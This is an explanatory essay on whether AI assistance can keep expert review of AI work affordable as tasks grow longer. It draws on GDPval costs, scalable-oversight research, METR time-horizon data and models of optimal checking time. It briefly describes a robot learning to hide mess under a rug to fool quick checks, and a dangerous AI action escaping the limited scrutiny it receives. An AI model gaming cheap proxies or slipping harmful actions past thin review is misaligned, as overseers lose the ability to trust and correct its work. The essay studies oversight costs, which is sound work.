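# Whether AI assistance can keep expert review of AI work affordable as tasks grow harder

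## Expert judgments of AI work and what they cost in time

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge what the systems produce. These verdicts are used to train the systems and later to measure how good they have become. Businesses that use AI also need verdicts to decide whether to accept finished work. Almost anyone could judge the work when it was a short chat reply, but it may now be a contract or a program of several thousand lines, which a lawyer or an engineer has to judge and which can take hours. Other AI systems can help, for example by pointing out mistakes. It is an open question whether such help cuts the experts' time faster than longer and more specialized work adds to it.

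A *judgment* is one decision by a person on whether a piece of AI work is correct, good or safe. The *reviewer* is the person who makes it, with or without an *assistant*, an AI system other than the one whose work is under review. *Expert hours per judgment* are the hours qualified people need to make one judgment of a stated accuracy. The definition includes accuracy because a reviewer could otherwise reduce the hours by reading less of the work.

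### Why the judges are people, and increasingly specialists

Developers usually train AI systems on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The system writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict what people will prefer, then trains the system to write answers that the second model scores highly. People also remain the main check on systems in daily use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

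Computers can check some work without a human judge. They can run a program and check whether the output is correct, which is why AI systems could learn so much programming by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who train AI for a living, AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what counts as good work in their fields.

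OpenAI has published the clearest figures on what a specialist's judgment costs. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built a test from real assignments in 44 occupations and had people from the same occupation compare AI and human work without knowing which was which. On the 220 published tasks, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task (the task length) and 109 minutes to judge a finished piece (the review time). The review cost $86 at median wages. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and at that rate the same 109 minutes would cost about $727.

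Those figures are for one judgment, and a test needs many. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If the experts graded the attempts one at a time, at over an hour each, testing a single model took roughly 2,000 expert hours. Even then, the human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

### The steps of one judgment

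Suppose an AI system has rewritten part of an email program. The change arrives as a pull request, a set of edits that a programmer must approve before it joins the shared code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review.

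The reviewer starts by working out what the change is for and what would count as success. The time this takes depends far more on specialization than on the length of the change. Someone who knows the product may need a few minutes for a change of any size, while a newcomer may first have to learn how the product works. The reviewer then reads the code, which takes roughly twice as long when there are twice as many lines. Among developers who could compare with the years before AI wrote code, 60% told Newman and colleagues that they saw oversized changes more often, and 13% said less often.

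Then the reviewer has to work out why the code does things this way and not another. This is more work when the change is long, because it contains more decisions, and when it is specialized, because only an insider sees the point of some of them. Human authors used to shorten this step by answering questions, but 49% of those developers say they now more often meet a submitter who cannot explain the change, while 26% say this happens less often.

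Locating the faults is harder still. Two parts of a change can each look right but conflict with each other, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of parts. Specialized knowledge matters as much. One engineer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone in. This was a missed error, meaning a fault that remains in the work after review has ended. A reviewer who did not know how people use the program would not have found it even by reading every line.

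Finally, the reviewer decides and writes down the reasons. Deciding takes little time unless a doubt remains, in which case the reviewer may have to return to the code. Writing time grows more with the number of faults than with the number of lines.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners to rank eight review activities by time spent. For AI-written changes, reasoning about difficult logic came first, followed by checking the tests and inspecting the surrounding code, and writing feedback came last. Understanding the intent from the author's description ranked fourth for AI-written changes, compared with first for human-written ones. These rankings are from memory, not measured times, but they suggest that reviewers of AI-written changes spend most of their time reconstructing the reasoning and looking for faults, the two steps that length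 and specialization both make longer.

### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check well or quickly on their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, introduced the problem with the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every practice run, so the training has to use signs that are quick to check, such as visible dirt on the floor, and a robot that learns from those may hide the mess under the rug. To make good use of limited oversight, the paper suggests showing the robot its true score on a small share of its runs, perhaps one in ten, so that it can learn which quick signs predict that score.

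Scalable oversight began as a question of cost, but *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses more on how to supervise systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The experiment covered both concerns. Some participants answered exam questions in fields they did not know, and others had five minutes to answer questions about stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. With help from an unreliable chat assistant, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Only four people did each task, so the results show that this kind of help can work but give little evidence of how well.

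Later papers treat the cost of human evaluation and the difficulty of the task as separate problems. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes evaluators' mistakes as tractable when they come from lack of time or attention, and as fundamental when people make them on hard tasks even with perfect information and extended time.

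### The budget per action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a July 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research argued that the central case is an AI that takes so many actions that people don't have time to investigate each one, though they could understand any one of them if they investigated long enough. On this view, scalable oversight aims to get judgments of a given quality with less human time. He thought most of the field had a less important difficulty in mind, in which an extremely powerful AI takes actions no human could understand.

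On this view, the key quantity is the expert time available per action. A project with 1,000 expert hours and 10,000 actions to check has six minutes for each. If every check took the 109 minutes of the OpenAI graders, the same hours would cover about 550 actions. Shlegeris grants that for arbitrarily subtle actions there is no difference between a check that takes too much time and one that is impossible, since some checks would use up all of the project's expert hours. But on this account, much of the risk comes from the first AI systems with transformative effects, which may not be much smarter than people. A dangerous action by such a system could quite plausibly escape the scrutiny it actually gets, even though it is implausible that it would escape the scrutiny of an entire project.

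The post also distinguishes two ways oversight can be too slow. Throughput is too low when a fixed budget yields too few judgments. Latency is too high when judgments arrive too late, so that AI agents sit idle until someone approves their next step, or a system in training learns from judgments of behaviour it no longer shows. Hiring a second reviewer doubles throughput, but each pull request still has to wait for one person to read it through. Help that shortens the steps of a judgment improves both throughput and latency.

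Shlegeris also raised the possibility that, if large models learn more from each example, the best way to train them may be with many fewer and much more expensive labels (the outputs of the oversight process, such as a score or a preference between two actions). A commenter pointed to a paper that had found such a gain in larger reinforcement learning models, though in a setting with several agents. Mallen and Belrose (2024) later studied the trade-off between many cheap labels and few good ones in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. Using fewer, better labels could lower the total cost of training even if each judgment took more expert hours. That would not help a company with a queue of AI-written pull requests, because each one needs its own verdict.

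Other commenters asked what it means to understand an action. One wondered what there would be to understand about a maze-solving AI's left turn apart from its whole plan. The reply gave the example of a pull request. The reviewer needs to know some of the code base, the tests that the AI added and the purpose of the change, and can look through the record of the AI's work if necessary. In a further exchange, it emerged that the reviewer only has to know how good the offered solution is, not what the best one would be, which is part of the reason review can take less time than doing the task. Another commenter agreed with the quantitative framing and linked to theoretical work on debate between AI systems and to a warning about arguments too tangled for a judge to follow.

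Events since 2024 have mostly gone the way the post suggests. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore but doesn't suggest that he couldn't read it.

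### What an assistant can take over

An assistant can write critiques, which are claims that a particular part of the work is wrong, and cite evidence for them, so that reviewers spend less time looking for faults. It can decide the clear cases itself and pass the others to people (routing). It can summarize a long piece of work so that the reviewer reads less. Two AI systems can argue for and against the work, leaving the reviewer to weigh the arguments. Experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria, which a model applies many times. If someone can write a formal specification of exactly what a program must do, a computer can check a proof that the program meets it.

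None of these approaches removes the burden of review entirely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that human oversight will stay expensive. It describes a fast-growing practice of delegating oversight to cheaper AI judges, but warns that these judges are less accurate and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate with two other methods and concludes that it is too early to rank them for agents in real use. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

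### Two opposed answers

A co-founder of the research organisation Transluce argues in *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* that assistance could improve along with the systems it checks, or even ahead of them. Finding a fault may take a long search, but confirming one that has been found is comparatively easy. For instance, it is hard to construct a situation in which a coding assistant slips malware into a user's program, but easy to recognize the malware afterwards. A model can therefore often do the confirming automatically, and developers can use its verdicts to train specialized assistants on enormous amounts of data. Transluce trained a small model this way to explain what makes individual neurons in a neural network fire, and it outperformed the much larger GPT-4. A reader asked how to train such assistants once the faults can fool expert programmers too. The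 co-founder replied that complicated properties should break down into simpler ones that can themselves be checked, though this is so far a hope.

Skeptics argue that checking AI work still depends on human reading and understanding. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss AI safety research, where many tasks have no clear criteria and human judgment is systematically flawed. If such a task is split into easier pieces, someone still has to combine them, and errors in the pieces may well be correlated. Training AI on human approval makes the problem worse, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* adds a "chicken-and-egg" problem, which is that people need grounds to trust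 an AI before they can rely on its help in deciding whether AI is safe.

How long a review takes depends largely on what the reviewer has to establish. A critique can show that the email program crashes, and the reviewer can confirm it in a minute by running the code. But to approve the change, the reviewer needs confidence that no serious fault remains, and there is usually no quick way to show that. Practitioners seem to notice the difference. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners what most often convinces them that they have checked enough. For AI-written code, 55% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases, compared with 29% for code written by a person.

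In a survey of working programmers by Newman and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% thought it had made it slower. Yet those who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who did not, perhaps because the most overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it.

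## How fast assistance must improve to offset longer tasks

The disagreement can be expressed as a comparison of two rates. Let L be the task length in hours of skilled human work, and suppose an unaided reviewer needs k·L^b hours to judge the result. The constant k is the review time for a one-hour task, and the exponent b determines how quickly review time grows with task length. Doubling the task length multiplies review time by 2 if b is 1, by about 1.4 if b is 0.5, and by about 2.3 if b is 1.2.

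If an expert needs k·L^b hours to judge a task of length L unassisted, and an assistant cuts that time to a fraction *a*, each judgment takes a·k·L^b expert hours. If L doubles every D months, L^b doubles every D/b months, so the hours stay flat only if *a* halves every D/b months with accuracy unchanged. If assistance improves more slowly, the expert time per judgment keeps rising, however helpful the assistant is.

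### A single saving and a steady rate

If D = 6 and b = 1, and an assistant cuts review time by 26%, the figure from a trial of AI-assisted court review, then *a* is 0.74. The saving offsets (D/b)·log₂(1/a) = 6 × 0.43, or about 2.6 months of growth. By then, tasks have grown enough that each judgment takes reviewers as long as it did before they had the assistant.

Assistance still makes every later judgment take 26% less time than it otherwise would, but a one-off saving doesn't change the percentage rate at which review time grows. To keep hours flat at this pace, assistance has to cut review to a quarter of its unaided time after one year, a sixteenth after two, and a sixty-fourth after three. A team that relied on savings of 26% would need a new one every 2.6 months, each cutting 26% from the time that remained after the earlier ones.

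Such a series can reach a limit. Suppose understanding the task and reaching a decision take 40% of an unaided review, and assistance speeds up only the search for faults. Even if it found every fault instantly, *a* would fall only to 0.4, which offsets about eight months of growth. Any further saving would have to come from those two steps.

### How fast tasks are growing

The most widely used measure of AI task length comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model should complete successfully half the time. METR (2026) estimated that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so D = 6 is close to the long-run pace.

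Growth may have become much faster since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. At face value, that is a doubling every two months, and a 26% saving would then offset less than one month of growth. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The newest update, from November 2026, has the same difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled it *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

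The break-even condition depends on the doubling time, not on the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human task times included. Systematic errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis did not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

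A doubling time measured over one range of task lengths may not hold for the next. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Extending the length of task AI can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

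Reviewers also care about the work that people actually hand to AI, where the measured horizons are much shorter. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can score, so they are the kind of work that least needs an expert's judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such benchmarks with figures from inside two AI companies, using OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a Google model card. An extrapolation from general benchmark scores gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. OpenAI's figure for its own work was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes, or 177 times shorter. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

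The contrast is smaller at lower reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. If people hand over tasks of that length and then sort the good results from the bad, reviewers will have to check hours-long work well before AI can do it reliably.

There is no comparable measurement of b. The GDPval averages (404 minutes to do a task, 109 to review it) give only one point on the curve, which is not enough to determine its slope, so b = 1 is a working assumption. It matches how reading time grows with the number of lines, but checking for conflicts between distant parts of the work could push b above 1. If b were 0.5 and D were seven months, a 26% saving would offset six months of growth.

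Evidence on how fast *a* falls is almost as thin. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compares two generations of assistant. METR gave people up to eight hours of active work to speed up a training script and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The same gain in reviewing would offset about five months of growth at D = 6, so a new generation would have to arrive at least every five months to keep up. However, the participants were doing the work rather than reviewing it, and they could measure their progress by timing the script.

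### Per judgment, per hour of work or per dollar

Hours per judgment is the right measure for a developer who needs a fixed number of judgments to train or test a model. It can mislead a company that buys AI work by the project, because one judgment on a month-long project covers far more work than one on a ten-minute task.

Dividing expert time by task length gives a·k·L^(b−1) hours of expert time per hour of human work replaced. If b is 1, review takes the same share of the work at any length, about 27% on the GDPval averages, and every improvement in assistance lowers it. If b is below 1, the share falls as tasks get longer, even if assistance doesn't improve. Assistance has to keep improving only if b is above 1, and the required pace is modest. With b = 1.2 and D = 6, halving *a* every 30 months would keep the share constant.

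The result is much worse when measured per hour of AI running time. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes on an average GDPval task, so an hour of running time produced work that needed about 24 hours of review. A faster model would raise that figure even if the tasks stayed the same. Some AI researchers now spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen, and no single person could read all the output that this much money buys.

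Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the dollar value of each task by multiplying the time it took by the median wage in the occupation. Value measured this way rises in proportion to task length, so the calculation of review cost per dollar of value is much the same as per hour of work. The average task was worth $361, so review cost 24 cents per dollar of value. But AI work may not keep selling at the price of human work. If competition halved the price, review would cost 48 cents per dollar even if reviewers worked just as fast.

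Even if review takes a constant share of the work, the total hours can grow beyond what a team can supply. With b = 1, ten times as much AI work needs ten times as many review hours. A business whose income grows with the work can hire more reviewers, but a safety team with a fixed number of experts has to check a smaller fraction of the work.

### The ceiling that review sets on speed

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by letting AI try each task first. The professional reviews the result and, if it is not good enough, does the task from scratch. Let H be the time the professional needs to do the task, R the review time, M the model's running time and w the win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work to a human's. The expected time is then

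M + R + (1 − w)·H

and the speedup is H divided by this sum. GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons. Its running time alone would have made it 90 times faster than a person, but the full sum is 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the professional working alone. The speedup shrinks to 1.12.

Letting the AI try first saves time only if its win rate times the professional's time to do the task alone (w·H) is larger than the model's time plus the review time (M + R). On these averages, that requires a win rate above about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was well below that, so trying it first made the professional slower. Even a model that took no time and had a 100% win rate would leave 109 minutes of review, compared with 404 minutes for the professional working alone, so the speedup could not exceed 404/109, or about 3.7.

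| Model | Win rate | Speedup with one try | Review as a share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 24% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 27% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 30% |
| Illustrative stronger model | 85% | 2.3 | 63% |
| Perfect and instant model | 100% | 3.7 | 100% |

The first four win rates and speedups come from Patwardhan and colleagues, and the rest follow from their formula. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, but the 85% figure is an assumption.

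Help with review increases the speedup more as the model improves, because the professional spends less time redoing the model's work. A 26% cut in review time would raise the speedup from 1.12 to 1.22 with GPT-5, but from 2.3 to 2.8 with the 85% model. The same cut would raise the ceiling from 3.7 to 5.0. Longer tasks don't change the ceiling if b is 1, because H and R then grow in proportion. They raise it if b is below 1 and lower it if b is above 1.

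Several of the assumptions make AI look less useful than it may be. The formula assumes the professional starts again whenever the model does not win, yet when experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". It also leaves out the review that human work normally gets. If that review also took 109 minutes, the ceiling would be 4.7. The task length is uncertain too. The summary statistics for the same 220 tasks give a mean of 9.49 hours instead of 404 minutes, which would put the ceiling at 5.2.

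Other assumptions favor the AI, namely that the reviewer never approves bad work and that a catastrophic mistake does no more harm than any other, although experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. Using averages also understates the rework, because failures are more common on the tasks that take longest to redo. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. For example, if a 100-minute task has a win rate of 60% and a 700-minute task has a win rate of 20%, multiplying the average failure rate by the average length gives 240 minutes of expected rework per task, but the true average is 300. The published speedups match a calculation from plain averages, so they probably overstate the saving.

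The professional could also ask the model to try again. If retries continue until one succeeds, the formula gives GPT-5 a speedup of 1.39, but every retry needs another full review, and GPT-4o would more than double the professional's time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which METR's results make doubtful. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, where retrying would only use up more of the reviewer's time. However, Patwardhan and colleagues note that retries could also go better than the formula assumes, because professionals would correct their instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing the same task.

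### The Novelty Bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a reason to expect human effort to keep growing in proportion to the work. Liang treats a task as a series of E separate decisions. A share ν of them is novel, meaning that the AI cannot reliably predict what the person wants, and the person has to specify those. The person also verifies the output, corrects errors and divides the task into pieces, at average costs per decision of c_v, c_c and c_d. Total human effort is

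(ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E

so a task with twice as many decisions takes twice the effort. Better AI shrinks the sum in brackets but leaves effort proportional to E. Effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms reach zero. Liang concludes that human effort is either linear in the size of the task or constant, with nothing in between.

Liang says that the linear growth is an assumption and calls its derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The paper's simulations cannot test this assumption because they give every decision the same fixed odds and costs. They produce exponents between 0.999 and 1.004, which confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about b.

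Liang presents the lack of a middle ground as a result, but it also depends on the four terms being constant. If any of them shrinks as the task gets longer, effort can grow more slowly than the task. Liang suggests that one instruction might settle many later decisions, or that the AI might learn what the person wants while it works, in which case the effort of specifying the task could grow only with the logarithm of its size. In theoretical work on debate between AI systems, the judge's effort grows equally slowly. Liang accepts that the lack of a middle ground is the prediction most likely to be wrong.

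Whether checking has to grow with the output depends on what the reviewer wants to know. If 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no error, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the decisions are wrong, whether the task has ten thousand decisions or a million. The reviewer can therefore estimate average quality without checking a larger sample for a longer task. But 1% of ten thousand is still 100 possible faults, and one of them could break everyone's email. Liang's assumption is much more reasonable for a reviewer who has to rule that out.

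Liang also argues from how errors accumulate. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80%, a person has to check every 22 steps, so at fixed reliability the number of checks grows in proportion to the task's length. At 99.9% reliability, a person only has to check every 223 steps. Liang adopts the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's rule of thumb that each further "nine" of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same engineering effort. Steady effort would then multiply the number of steps between checks by ten at regular intervals. If tasks double in length every six months, one more nine every 20 months would keep the number of checks per task constant.

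With the exponent b fixed at 1, hours per judgment can still stay constant if the coefficient falls fast enough each year. Liang's distinction between the coefficient and the exponent therefore does not settle whether review stays affordable.

The studies that Liang cites in support do not measure how effort grows with task length either. In a METR trial, for example, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. This suggests that directing and checking the tools took a lot of time, but the trial does not show how that time would change on a task ten times as long. A direct test would time reviewers using the same assistant on tasks of very different lengths, then compare how steeply review time rises with task length for successive generations of assistant.

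### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) raise a similar worry using an economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result cannot fall in the same way, because it depends on human time and on how long people must wait to see whether the work was good. As the gap between the two costs widens, AI systems can do more and more work that people cannot afford to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu say this explains why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds.

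Catalini and colleagues expect *a* to fall too slowly to meet the break-even condition. The gap between the curves follows from that expectation, which the optimists dispute. Catalini and colleagues do not think the outcome is fixed, however. They warn that using AI to verify AI spreads shared blind spots, but they also expect that better monitoring tools and AI systems that extend human abilities could let verification keep pace.

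Their model also covers what companies do when checking becomes too expensive. A company can use the work unchecked, keep the profit and leave much of the risk to others. Or its reviewers might skim, which reduces review time even though assistance has not improved.

The supply of experts may also shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and AI is taking over much of what juniors used to do. Senior experts are turning their knowledge into training data for systems that may replace them. A shortage would raise experts' hourly pay, making each judgment more expensive even if it took no longer. But growth in task length would probably affect the cost more than rising pay. With D = 6 and b = 1, if expert pay rose by 10% a year, assistance would have to halve review time every 5.6 months instead of every six to keep the cost of a judgment flat.

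## Measuring time saved together with errors missed

A cut in review time counts only if accuracy holds, and timing the review doesn't measure accuracy. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. By hand, the brief takes 90 minutes. One analyst checks the AI's draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 minutes more than the first, but leaves both wrong figures in the brief for someone else to deal with.

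### Time saved, excess missed errors and the break-even cost

Lijo therefore measures both *time saved* and *excess missed errors*. Time saved is the reduction in working time with AI help, as a share of the time people take without it. Excess missed errors is the share of finished pieces that contain an error with AI help, minus the same share without it. The groups compared can be people doing a task with and without AI, or reviewers judging the same AI work with and without an assistant. To count the errors, an auditor inspects the finished work of both groups without knowing which group produced it.

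Help that saves time and adds no errors is worth having. If it saves time but adds errors, the answer depends on what a missed error costs. Suppose an assistant saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so it pays only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost:

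break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra missed errors per task

Health economists use a similar ratio to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. The ratio also applies to an assistant that slows reviewers down but catches more errors. Such an assistant is worth using only if a missed error costs more than the break-even figure.

A wrong color on a slide wastes far less than ten hours, and a fault that stops people reading their email wastes far more. Scott's *The Workslop Crisis*, an article from the software company Workday, cites an estimate by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford that a colleague needs about two hours to rework a piece of "workslop", AI content that looks professional but has little substance. At that rate, saving 18 minutes per task would make up for as many as 15 extra bad pieces per hundred tasks. In another experiment, consultants with AI were faster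 but more often wrong, and Lijo calculates that the time they saved would be cancelled out if each extra error wasted only about 48 minutes.

The measure does not count cases where a reviewer rejects sound work, which takes time but adds no missed errors. If a developer trains a model on the verdicts, each wrong rejection also adds a wrong label to the training data.

### How long a reviewer should check

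Lijo, an independent researcher, also models how much checking is worth doing. The mathematics comes from the search theory that Bernard Koopman published for the US Navy in the 1940s and extended in the 1950s. Lijo credits Koopman and presents only the application to AI as new. The derivation is correct and takes a few steps.

An AI's draft contains a fault with probability q. If there is a fault, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is

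1 − e^(−V/κ)

This holds when each further minute of review is equally likely to reveal any given remaining fault. With κ = 5, the reviewer finds 63% of faults within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen.

A fault that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that the reviewer misses costs c minutes later, so each find saves c − R minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a find, times that saving, comes to more than a minute. After V minutes the chance per minute is (q/κ)·e^(−V/κ), so the reviewer should stop when

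(q/κ)·e^(−V/κ)·(c − R) = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ·ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the AI's error rate q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves, and the reviewer should not start. Above q†, the share of drafts that still contain an error after the best amount of checking is always q†. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is 0.85%. The best checking time is then 12.3 minutes per draft for an AI that errs 10% of the time and 4.3 minutes for one that errs 2% of the time, but 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases. A better AI therefore saves the reviewer time but does not make the final work more accurate until its error rate falls below q† and checking can stop.

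A reviewer who trusts the AI too much works faster but misses more errors. Suppose the AI errs 10% of the time but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%. The reviewer will check for less than a minute, which saves about 12 minutes per draft. Missed errors rise from 0.85% to 8.5%, and the extra ones add about 46 minutes per draft later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. In general, a reviewer who believes the AI errs m times less often than it does loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided the reviewer still checks a little. Overestimating the error rate wastes much less time. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs ten times more often than it does loses about seven minutes to needless checking.

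Reviewers rarely know the numbers in the formula. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins (2026) reports an argument by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, that people can usually tell when they have finished writing something, but not when to stop checking, because they don't know whether an error exists or what it would look like. Showing with 95% confidence that q is below 0.85% takes 352 checked drafts, all clean. Those drafts have to be of the same kind as the ones that will go unchecked, and a new model would require a new set.

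The model also makes the convenient assumptions that each draft has at most one fault that matters, that repairs always work, and that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any fault. The last assumption is doubtful for specialized work, where a reviewer may read the faulty line without recognizing the problem. Lijo tried other detection curves and found that the logarithmic relationship no longer held, although over-trust still never made the reviewer slower or more accurate.

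### Checking time on harder tasks

Longer and more specialized tasks make faults harder to find, which raises κ. If the cost of a missed error also grows, so that c − R doubles whenever κ does, then q† stays the same and the best checking time doubles too. Improvements in the AI reduce checking time only logarithmically. A tenfold fall in its error rate, whether from 50% to 5% or from 10% to 1%, cuts checking time by 2.3κ minutes.

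For example, if κ doubles from 5 to 10 minutes, the AI's error rate has to fall from 10% to 2.9% to keep checking time at 12.3 minutes. If κ doubles again, the rate has to fall to 1.6%. The required reductions get smaller because the error rate is approaching q†, where checking stops altogether. Review could stay affordable this way, but only if AI becomes more reliable while its tasks get harder. On OpenAI's professional tasks, win rates fell as the tasks got longer.

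If the loss from a missed error stays fixed, checking time alone can be a very misleading measure. The table applies Lijo's formula with c − R = 590 minutes. Its last column gives the time needed to keep missed errors at 0.85%.

| Average time to find a fault (κ) | AI error rate | Best checking time | Drafts with a missed error | Checking time at constant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 12.3 min |
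| 5 min | 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min |
| 20 min | 10% | 21.6 min | 3.4% | 49.4 min |
| 20 min | 1% | none | 1% | 3.3 min |
| 60 min | 10% | none | 10% | 148 min |

With an error rate of 10%, the best checking time rises to about 22 minutes as κ grows, then falls to zero when κ reaches 59 minutes. By then a search takes so long that accepting the errors is the better choice. A company that recorded only review time would see its reviewers getting faster, even though one draft in ten was going out wrong. Expert hours per judgment are measured at a stated accuracy, so they correspond to the last column, where the time rises in proportion to κ.

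An assistant that points reviewers to faults lowers κ. In the first row, halving κ would cut the best checking time from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes (36%) and halve the missed errors. If the reviewer held accuracy constant instead, the time would fall by 50%. A good assistant can even lengthen reviews. With κ = 20 and an AI error rate of 4%, the best checking time is only 3.3 minutes. Halving κ raises it to 8.6 minutes, because checking is now more likely to find an error. Someone who measured only review time would conclude that the assistant had failed, even though missed errors fall from 3.4% to 1.7%.

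### METR's trials of experienced developers

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial that timed people working with and without AI. It found that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

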